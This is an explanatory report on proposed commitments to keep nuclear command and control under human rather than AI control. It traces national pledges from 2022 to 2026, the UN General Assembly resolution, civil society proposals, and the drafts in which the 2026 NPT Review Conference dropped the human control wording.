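# Proposed commitments on AI in nuclear command and control at the 2026 NPT Review Conference

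## What is the Review Conference, and what had nuclear-armed states already promised about AI?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members normally meet every five years at a Review Conference to assess how the treaty is working and try to agree on a joint document. The eleventh conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Before and during it, governments and civil society groups asked for a commitment that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), would control nuclear weapons and decisions to use them. The conference ended without an agreed document, and therefore without that commitment.

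All five of the nuclear powers that the treaty recognises had already made similar promises, alone or with others. The wording varies a good deal, and it determines how much of the process of launching a nuclear weapon a state could automate without breaking its promise.

### The treaty and its reviews

The NPT entered into force in 1970. It has 191 states parties according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which counts North Korea, although its 2003 withdrawal remains in legal dispute. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the treaty's nuclear-weapon States, or P5, because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon States. Under the treaty's bargain, as described in the United Nations' report on the 2026 closing session, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome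 amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, the non-nuclear-weapon States agree not to acquire nuclear arms, the P5 pursue disarmament under Article VI, and the treaty promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined.

Three annual preparatory sessions precede each Review Conference, which lasts four weeks and divides its work among three main committees. The first committee handles disarmament. Under the draft rules of procedure in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the parties should make every effort to settle matters of substance by consensus. The rules also allow a vote, but the president must first postpone it for 48 hours and seek agreement. A proposal then needs two thirds of those voting, and that majority must include more than half of the states taking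 part. The Indian defence institute MP-IDSA notes in *NPT Review Conference 2026* that the parties rely on consensus in practice, which gives each of them something close to a veto. By its count, five of the ten conferences before 2026 adopted a consensus document, most recently in 2010.

An outcome document is a political commitment that no court or inspectorate enforces. It does not amend the treaty. Amending the treaty would require approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States. A failed conference does not weaken the treaty either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told reporters on the last day of the 2026 conference that the legal obligations remained.

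A document that does pass can still shape what states do. The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan that asked all parties to report on how they carry out the treaty, and the nuclear-weapon States to report on disarmament as well. Some of the promises on human control described below appear in those reports. France, Russia and the United Kingdom had reported by the eve of the 2026 conference, but China and the United States had not, according to *Messages from Moscow*, an article in the nuclear policy newsletter Strategic Simplicity.

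### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. In the sensing stage, satellites and radars pick up the heat of a rocket motor or the track of an incoming object. In the assessment stage, officers use software to help judge whether the signals mean an attack, how large it is and where it comes from. Commanders and officials then advise the national leader on options, and the leader decides. The system transmits a coded order to the forces, whose crews check that it is genuine and execute it by launching. AI could be used at any of these stages, so "AI in NC3" may mean a program that sorts infrared images or one that fires a missile.

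Keeping people in charge is usually called having a "human in the loop". *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, uses the US Department of Defense's definition. In the Department's 2012 wording, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a specific target until an operator has selected it and authorised the attack. A human "on the loop" supervises and can stop an automated action, but the system chooses and attacks targets without waiting for that person. If the human is out of the loop, the system does everything itself.

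The Department wrote this definition for weapons that attack targets. It fits the last stages of NC3 well but the early ones poorly, because a radar warning involves no target to authorise. A state can therefore keep a human in the loop at launch even if software produces most of the information that person has.

### The promises, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had set up, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The United Kingdom made the earliest national pledge on the Arms Control Association's list. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems, and urged other nuclear-weapon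 States to make similar commitments.

Within weeks, a joint working paper followed from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, known to diplomats as the P3. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) is dated 29 July 2022, three days before that year's Review Conference opened. In it the P3 promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The promise does not mention AI, and the P3 described it as consistent with long-standing policy. It is one of nine items listed under risk reduction. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* uses that term for information exchanges, operational constraints and transparency measures that are less formal than arms control and aim to make accidental or inadvertent nuclear war less likely. The P3 offered their list as examples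 of what "the Review Conference could endorse", so three nuclear powers had themselves suggested in 2022 that an NPT conference might endorse human control.

The United States repeated the promise in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, with two changes. It referred to keeping a human "in the loop", and it applied the promise to the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

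In 2024, South Korea hosted a summit in the intergovernmental series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's Blueprint for Action repeated the P3 wording almost unchanged and called such control "especially crucial". The P3 and Pakistan were among the states that endorsed it. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by China or Russia.

China made its commitment in different words. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. Their statement did not define its terms or set up a procedure for carrying it out.

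The US Congress then wrote a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when US forces carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. It is the only promise in this series that a legislature enacted, and it binds only the United States.

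China's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to the subject in more general terms. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, it calls for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. That sentence does not single out nuclear weapons. The paper's passage on controlling the nuclear force, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), does not mention AI. It describes a highly centralised command whose units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Elsewhere in the paper, China says it is improving capabilities that include early warning, command and control, and rapid response, and argues that no measure for reducing nuclear risk can apply to all nuclear-weapon States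 alike.

Russia made its pledge alone, in its national report to the 2026 conference, months after voting against a Mexico-led UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It promised "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by the highest military and political leadership, and called this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress. The quoted passage refers to technology in general and does not mention AI. Strategic Simplicity describes the pledge as encouraging and apparently the first of its kind from Russia.

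France had filed its report a year early, at the 2025 preparatory session, and Reaching Critical Will lists it in *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. The French report refers to the P3 commitment of 2022 in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The US report came last, in May 2026 according to the Arms Control Association, after the conference had opened. In it, the Trump administration committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use and in carrying them out.

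India and Pakistan have not joined the treaty. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control. Pakistan has backed "meaningful human control" over such decisions and urged all nuclear-weapon States to endorse it.

### What each formula leaves open

The P3 wording covers the most stages of a nuclear decision. "Informing" includes sensing, assessment and advice, and "executing" includes transmission and launch. But the commitment applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions those are. A government that classed the first sorting of satellite images as routine could automate it entirely. The three governments also did not specify what control requires, such as whether an officer with a few seconds to confirm a computer's assessment is in control.

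The P3 formula assumes that a person takes the decision but does not say so outright. National doctrine makes this explicit. France reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its President. The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) states that only the Prime Minister can authorise nuclear use, and presents this rule as the guarantee of political control.

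The Biden–Xi wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a computer detects a launch, classifies it as an attack and recommends a particular strike. The president approves it, and other computers then send the order and fire the missiles. This sequence would comply with the 2024 text because a person controlled the decision. It would breach the P3 formula unless people also took part in the critical steps before and after the decision.

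In the table below, "open" means that the wording puts no limit on AI at that stage.

| Promise | Sensing, assessment, advice | Decision | Transmission, execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI strategy, June 2022 | Open | Human political control | Human political control; technical steps open |
| P3 paper, 2022, and REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Human control of "critical" actions | Assumed to be human | Human control of "critical" actions |
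| US posture review, October 2022 | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | The President | Human in the loop for "critical" actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Open | Human control | Open |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Open | The President | "Positive human actions" |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Open | Ultimate human responsibility | Weapons under human control; transmission unclear |
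| Russia's report, 2026 | "Decisive" human role, not broken down by stage | The President | Strict control by the leadership, not broken down by stage |
| US report, 2026 | Human in the loop "in all cases" | The President | Human in the loop "in all cases" |

The latest US text is on its face the strictest, since it drops the word "critical". But it does not specify how many people must take part in informing the President, or what they must be able to check. One analyst reading the output of an otherwise automatic warning system might be enough. China's text is the hardest to rank, because people can be responsible for an outcome without taking part in producing it.

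Governments could close some of these gaps by agreeing on definitions, but Russia has resisted the terms most often proposed. In December 2024, responding to a General Assembly resolution on military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and words such as predictability and explainability into international agreements because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. The complaint has some merit, but it applies equally to the "decisive human involvement and judgment" that Russia offered in 2026. Russia's position also made it likely to object to the phrase Pakistan had endorsed, which mattered because the conference worked by consensus.

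### The supposed P5 statement of 2024, and the Beijing meeting

The P5 issued no joint statement in 2024 on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, though people sometimes refer to one. Their last agreed text dates from January 2022, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes. It reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and did not deal with AI. The five met three times in 2024, in Riyadh in February, Geneva in July and Dubai in December. The Russian and Chinese press releases in the James Martin Center's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) mention a discussion of nuclear doctrines at Dubai, but nothing about AI at any of the three meetings.

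The mistake probably comes from confusing separate events. In 2024 the United States publicly urged China and Russia to match the P3 promise, and later that year it reached its statement with China. The P3 paper and the Biden–Xi statement together cover four of the five nuclear-weapon States, all but Russia, though the two commitments are worded differently.

The US–China statement has had no visible follow-up. Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, in the third week of the Review Conference. When asked about nuclear matters the next day, Trump said that "denuclearization" had come up and that the response was very positive, but he did not want to say that anyone had committed to anything. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the conference, found no progress on the nuclear questions before the delegates and does not report either president mentioning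 the 2024 statement. Trump expected to meet Xi up to four times that year. The association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, listed no US–China text on human control later than November 2024, and the association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

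## What did states and civil society ask the 2026 conference to adopt?

The proposals ranged from a one-sentence promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons to a ban on AI anywhere in NC3. Others concerned cyberattacks, regular talks and national reviews of nuclear systems. Some specialists advised the conference to begin with AI's peaceful uses instead. Most of these ideas had circulated for at least a year before the delegates met, and the nuclear-armed states had already shown their views on one of the more ambitious ones in a UN General Assembly vote.

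### From the 2022 draft to the 2025 preparatory session

The parties failed to adopt a final document in 2022. According to Schiff and Ashtakala's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (2026), the draft called for the nuclear-weapon States to hold more intensive "regular dialogue", among themselves and with the other parties, on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risk.

At the third preparatory session, in New York in April and May 2025, delegates spoke about AI directly. Thailand warned that combining AI, cyber and space technologies with nuclear command could bring "catastrophic escalation". Brazil called AI in nuclear command and control potentially "profoundly destabilising" and said it could also lead states to expand their arsenals. Kazakhstan spoke of "miscalculation and misuse".

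The African Group proposed that states keep "full and meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems", according to *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira 2025). South Korea asked the Review Conference to call on all nuclear-weapon States to endorse the P3 promise of 2022.

China objected when "meaningful human control" appeared in the session's draft recommendations, saying that the term had no internationally agreed definition. The revised draft instead called on the nuclear-weapon States to reaffirm that they would "maintain human control over decisions to use" the weapons and their delivery systems. This dropped the word "meaningful" and applied the commitment to decisions rather than to the weapons themselves. Like the Biden–Xi statement, the revised draft put no clear limit on AI in warning or transmission. The session ended without adopting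 any recommendations, so the 2026 conference did not have even this weaker text as an agreed starting point.

### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and presented a draft resolution in October, noting that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries, had raised the same concern.

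The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged the nuclear-weapon States that had not yet done so to publish policies that affirm and implement such control, and that state that NC3 systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments would report on these measures voluntarily, as far as national security allowed. The resolution is not binding, but its demand is broader than the P3 promise because it is not limited to "critical" actions.

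The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the P3, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although four of the P5 had promised some form of human control.

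The P3 explained their opposition in a joint statement delivered by France, *Explanation of vote* (2025). They complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their own promise. The complaint is only partly fair, because the preamble mentions AI's potential for verifying disarmament and says that nuclear applications should contribute to risk reduction, though it has little on benefits within NC3 itself. The United States probably had a broader objection. It also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which France and the United Kingdom did not oppose, and Klare reports that the United States feared a system of global governance with central control over the technology.

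Russia called the initiative premature. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate argued that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. He also said that such talks should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider discussions of strategic stability. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond NC3 and to recognise that nuclear-armed states manage their systems differently.

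Some sympathetic governments also had reservations. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and left the follow-up vague (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Zimbabwe (2025) stressed that its vote for human control was not permission to use or threaten to use the weapons.

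Egypt, then coordinator of the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that presses for nuclear disarmament, supported the resolution but regretted how much the consultations had weakened it. It said the nuclear-weapon States had still refused to support it. Because the review conference worked by consensus, their opposition suggested that similar commitments would be hard to adopt there.

### Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

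The Stockholm Initiative's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025) contains the most detailed requests. The initiative is a group of non-nuclear-weapon States, 14 of which sponsored the paper, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. They submitted it to the 2025 preparatory session but addressed its recommendations to the 2026 conference.

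They asked the nuclear-weapon States to commit, or recommit, to "maintaining human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons". China and the P3 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) had already made this commitment. Russia had not when the paper appeared, but it had by the eve of the conference.

Elsewhere in the paper, the sponsors described a joint commitment to keep people in control of, and involved in, any decision that "could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon". This wider wording could cover an officer's decision to report an attack or a commander's decision to raise the alert level, well before a president considers a launch. The sponsors thus proposed two scopes without choosing between them. They also did not act as a bloc, since Argentina sponsored the paper in April 2025 but voted against Mexico's resolution in December.

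### Human control over NC3 as a whole

Several civil society groups wanted the commitment to cover the entire command system. Three leaders of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, asked all nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful human control and oversight over nuclear command and control systems". *The NPT at a Crossroads* (Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and colleagues, 2026) combined this request with one for more time to decide. More time would help an officer who otherwise has only seconds to confirm a computer's assessment, but it would take more than a declaration, because states would have to change how their forces operate.

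Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), proposed the strictest measure, an outright ban on AI in NC3. It wrote in WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026) that states with nuclear weapons "must not incorporate artificial intelligence" into these systems, and recommended that other states support prohibition and regulation. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of physicians, listed AI in nuclear command among the "threat multipliers" that increase the risk of nuclear war, alongside cyberwarfare and the climate crisis.

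A ban would avoid the argument about how much human control is enough, but it would need a definition of AI. Mennesson and Harjani define AI as systems trained on large datasets, excluding software that follows pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, a government could keep a fully automatic rule-based launch system without breaking the ban. Reaching Critical Will also asked for "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, which would rule out such a system. But China had rejected that phrase the year before.

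### Measures against particular risks

The Stockholm Initiative also wanted nuclear-weapon States to "refrain from any attacks or interference" in other states' NC3. The concern is that an intruder could falsify warning signals or alter data, convincing leaders that a nonexistent attack is under way. Keeping a human in the loop offers limited protection because the person deciding would be relying on the corrupted information. The sponsors asked all parties, and the nuclear-weapon States in particular, to report regularly on their concrete steps against risks from emerging technologies.

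Working paper NPT/CONF.2026/WP.32 came from the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a different group with some of the same members. *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) had 12 sponsors: Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The paper does not mention AI, but its list of risk reduction measures on which the conference would "encourage further work" includes "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". This would not have required any government to do anything specific. The general wording may have been the most that 12 states with different alliances could agree on. The members can hardly all have been indifferent to AI, since Mexico was a sponsor.

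AI was not prominent in the other early papers either. None of the first 15 working papers listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has AI in its title. One, by Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, concerned national reports by the nuclear-weapon States and face-to-face discussion of them. Several governments had put their promises of human control in such reports, so these discussions would have given other parties a chance to ask what the promises meant.

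### Dialogue among the nuclear-weapon States

The Stockholm Initiative revived the 2022 idea of dialogue and made its purpose more specific. It asked the nuclear-weapon States to use their regular P5 meetings, and talks with other parties, to reach a common understanding of how emerging technologies affect NC3 and nuclear decisions. They would then identify risk reduction measures "through a common framework".

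This request for talks came closest to Russia's stated preference for discussion among nuclear-armed states. Alvira notes that the United States had already tried to bring AI into the P5 process in March 2023, warning that irresponsible use of AI to inform or support nuclear operations could affect nuclear risks. A commitment to talk is the easiest kind to accept, and a government can honour it for years without changing any of its systems.

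### National fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government checks its own nuclear weapons, warning sensors and command systems for faults that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Stockholm Initiative encouraged nuclear-weapon States to conduct "independent reviews" of the safety, security and reliability of their weapons and related systems if they had not already done so. The reviews would cover threats from emerging technologies.

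Five organisations took up the idea in February 2026: the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the European Leadership Network, China's Grandview Institution and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) warns that using AI for attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. Its signatories called on every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its safeguards, possibly through internal reviews. They also suggested that the P5 consider "a Joint Statement in support of nuclear fail-safe" to coincide with the Review Conference.

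The signatories included former US senator Sam Nunn, former British defence secretary Des Browne, a former commander of India's strategic forces and a former Pakistani army chief. The only signatory listed under Russia was an independent researcher, so the statement had little obvious influence on the Russian government.

The signatories argued that strengthening safeguards in this way requires no negotiation, treaty or verification. A review could also examine matters that a declaration leaves open, such as whether an analyst has the time and data to challenge a computer's assessment. But other parties might learn only that a review had taken place. The signatories spoke of internal reviews, whereas the Stockholm Initiative wanted independent ones, and a military organisation that has just installed an AI system may be less critical of it than an outside reviewer would be.

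### The European Leadership Network's part

The European Leadership Network (ELN), whose members include former ministers, diplomats and officials, holds no formal policy positions. Its publications present their authors' views, and the fail-safe statement is best read as the view of its signatories.

The European Leadership Network (ELN) began working on the subject well before the conference. It commissioned four bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British views, including *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). Its report *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) then compared the P5's positions and recommended multilateral and bilateral steps. Alice Saltini, then an ELN fellow, spoke at a discussion on AI and nuclear decision-making during the 2024 preparatory session in Geneva. IFSH, a peace research institute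 in Hamburg, describes the discussion in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

A later project, Nuclear and New Technologies, received funding from the German foreign ministry and used AI to study nuclear crises. At the 2025 session, the European Leadership Network presented an AI simulation and a prototype "digital twin", a computer model of a system on which users can test changes. The presenters said that such tools could support fail-safe reviews and reveal possible points of failure in NC3. They also proposed using AI to generate synthetic data where historical data are scarce. That scarcity is also a serious limitation, because there have been few real nuclear crises against which to check the results.

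The European Leadership Network (ELN, 2026) announced two side events for the Review Conference: one with Norway on 28 April about the nuclear test ban treaty, and one on 1 May to introduce NURIST, a prototype that simulates how risk reduction measures might affect escalation. The announcement included no proposed commitment on human control. In *Network reflections* (Ajudeonu, Baldus and colleagues, 2026), ELN staff members Oliver Meier and Jana Baldus urged European states to promote fail-safe reviews.

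### Starting with safeguards and civilian uses

Alongside its warnings, the Stockholm Initiative asked parties to "actively discuss" how AI could help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also asked all parties, especially the more technically advanced, to commit to exploring how emerging technologies could strengthen verification.

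Alvira, a researcher in New Delhi, thought the conference should begin with AI in safeguards because it offered more common ground than command and control. She expected the nuclear-weapon States to resist detailed talks on command and control because they consider it a national security matter, and she feared that another divisive subject would make consensus even harder. The IAEA had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and AI could help inspectors review the footage, spot construction in satellite images and search documents in many languages. She recommended an independent expert group, IAEA briefings and a commitment by parties to support the agency's responsible use of AI. Agreement on these points might later make the military questions easier to discuss.

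Schiff and Ashtakala, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made a similar case. They suggested that the P3 and the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of non-nuclear-weapon States, form an informal coalition to promote civilian uses. The coalition would present AI's benefits in national statements, call for a technical dialogue with the IAEA, and create an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" to train power plant operators in developing countries.

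Faster review of safeguards camera footage would not address the main danger, which is a false warning reaching a president. The approach also awkwardly places the burden on non-nuclear-weapon States, which the NPT requires to accept safeguards, while the P5 control the weapons. Alvira acknowledged that many governments distrust efforts to strengthen non-proliferation without matching progress on disarmament, and that AI in safeguards raises its own disputes over confidentiality, bias and liability. She did not want command and control dropped from the agenda. Her advice makes sense as a way to get some agreement on AI, but it gives no reason to expect agreement on nuclear command to follow.

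### Expectations on the eve of the conference

In February 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, briefed delegates on what AI means for disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The nuclear–AI nexus*, 2026), as part of a series that Switzerland sponsored. But according to a summary on Citizen Portal, Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that work on AI in nuclear command was under way in Geneva and elsewhere, and that the NPT review might not address military AI directly.

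Few analysts expected much from the conference. Hallberg and colleagues called the prospects for a positive outcome slim without credible steps to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, and Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will saw little reason for hope in the three preparatory sessions. On AI, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argued that great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limited what the General Assembly resolution could do.

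Risk reduction seemed the most likely exception. In *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), Federica Dall'Arche described risk reduction and measures to prevent miscalculation as probably the only politically feasible area for cooperation. A promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control fell within that area, and each of the P5 had made one in some form by April 2026. They were much less certain to accept a common version negotiated with the other parties.

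## What happened to the proposals during and after the conference?

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated five drafts of an outcome document. The first three called for human control in some form. The fourth, which delegates received a day before the conference ended, dropped this call, and the fifth did not restore it. Viet then closed the conference without asking for a decision on the fifth draft, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

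### From the zero draft to Rev. 2

Viet released the zero draft on 6 May, in the second week, which was unusually early. Elbahtimy notes in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026) that delegates at the 2022 conference saw no comparable text until the final week. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), the draft called for the "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times". The word "effective" may have been a deliberate choice, since China had rejected "meaningful human control" the year before and Russia had opposed the same phrase in international agreements.

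The zero draft also contained a passage on reducing the risks of emerging technologies. It gave as examples interference in command and control and the "entanglement" of conventional and strategic forces. The United Nations quotes these examples in its account of the closing session. Forces are entangled when, for instance, one satellite serves both nuclear and conventional units, so an attack meant to blind the conventional units looks like the start of a nuclear strike.

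There was broad support for keeping nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) under human control. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of this. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

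Several states found the zero draft too weak. Some said it did not deal adequately with AI in NC3. The Arms Control Association reports that others wanted it to require effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as well as over the weapons themselves. Without that requirement, a government could argue that it controls its weapons because soldiers guard the warheads and hold the launch codes, even if a computer has in effect chosen the response to an attack.

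Rev. 1 followed on 13 May and partly addressed these complaints. Its paragraph 60 referred to the risks of "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence", wording that the Arms Control Association attributes to pressure from states that wanted stronger and more specific language. Delegations commented on the new text over the next two days. The association's report on that debate lists objections to several neighbouring paragraphs: the United States and Russia opposed a call for no-first-use policies, China disliked a passage on multilateral arms control, and France and Russia resisted language that made disarmament more urgent. It lists no objection to paragraph 60. That is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because the report is a summary by two observers who could not see all of the work. The subsidiary bodies of the main committees were closed to civil society, according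 to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 4* (2026).

The secretariat circulated Rev. 2, which contained the most emphatic wording of the series, on the evening of Sunday 17 May. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), it called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. Neither call remained in the text four days later.

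| Text | Human control | AI and other emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures to reduce risks, including interference in command and control |
| Rev. 1, 13 May | Still called for | Risks of "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev. 2, 17 May | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures to reduce risks, with AI named |
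| Rev. 3, 21 May | None | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev. 4, 22 May | None | Discussions on risks and benefits, as in Rev. 3 |

### How the wording disappeared

On Monday 18 May, Viet opened a public debate on Rev. 2 and took the paragraphs in order, starting with the preamble. China's delegate welcomed the text as a basis for work but said it was still some distance from consensus and suggested that all sides would have to make deletions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript (2026). Delegates spent most of the afternoon on how the preamble should describe the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and whether to add that states must exercise it in conformity with the treaty (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty*, 2026). Two full sessions ended before they had finished the preamble's 19 paragraphs, and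 human control came much later in the text, among the 93 operative paragraphs.

The conference never discussed the AI paragraph in public. On Tuesday some states asked for the meeting to be closed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026), and Viet moved the talks into private session, without broadcasts, civil society or international organisations. Governments that care about different paragraphs need to trade one for another, as Elbahtimy explains, and the line-by-line reading had prevented that. Outsiders could not see what governments traded in the closed session.

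Rev. 3 came out early on Thursday 21 May. It had 45 operative paragraphs, fewer than half as many as Rev. 2. It replaced the language on human control and AI with a single reference to discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, listed among other risk reduction topics. A government could have complied by attending a meeting. The mention of benefits also addressed a complaint that the P3 and Japan had made the previous autumn about Mexico's General Assembly resolution.

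Viet also weakened the substance of the surrounding text, which suggests that pruning alone does not explain the loss. In Rev. 2 the nuclear-weapon States were to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", such as keeping forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". In Rev. 3 they were only to "explore voluntary measures", and the text added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures", which is close to China's position in its 2025 white paper. Deleting the example about alert levels also affects human control, since lower alert levels generally give people more time to check a warning. Elbahtimy judged that the new draft would ease objections from states reluctant to accept constraints on military AI, and called it a clear setback for those that wanted to address AI in strategic decisions.

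Supporters had little chance to restore the wording. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 8* (2026) reported that Viet told delegates "divergences seem to outnumber convergences" and asked them to consider whether they could accept the document as a whole, without trying to improve individual paragraphs. He remained available for private consultations. Overnight, he mostly made further deletions, and Rev. 4 appeared on 22 May with no mention of human control.

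### Was it Russia alone?

Russia is the only state that the published accounts name as objecting to the human control wording. Sethi and Samudra write that Russia called the reference unnecessary and that the text was then dropped, though they do not say at which meeting. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in InDepthNews (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. He lists the deletion among the changes in the final version, but it had happened a day earlier.

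Other accounts blame the nuclear-weapon States together. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the five worked jointly to remove from the draft specific commitments to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons, but their article does not mention human control. The complaint about the five states' "intransigence" in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) concerns new steps in general and disarmament in particular, and does not mention human control either.

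Sethi and Samudra combine the two explanations. They name Russia as the objector, and conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group refused even a softer formula and want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use "as a bargaining chip for future negotiations". They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and it fits poorly with what four of the five had done. The P3 had suggested in 2022 that a review conference might endorse human control, China had affirmed it jointly with the United States in 2024, and the United States had promised a human in the loop "in all cases" in its national report of May 2026.

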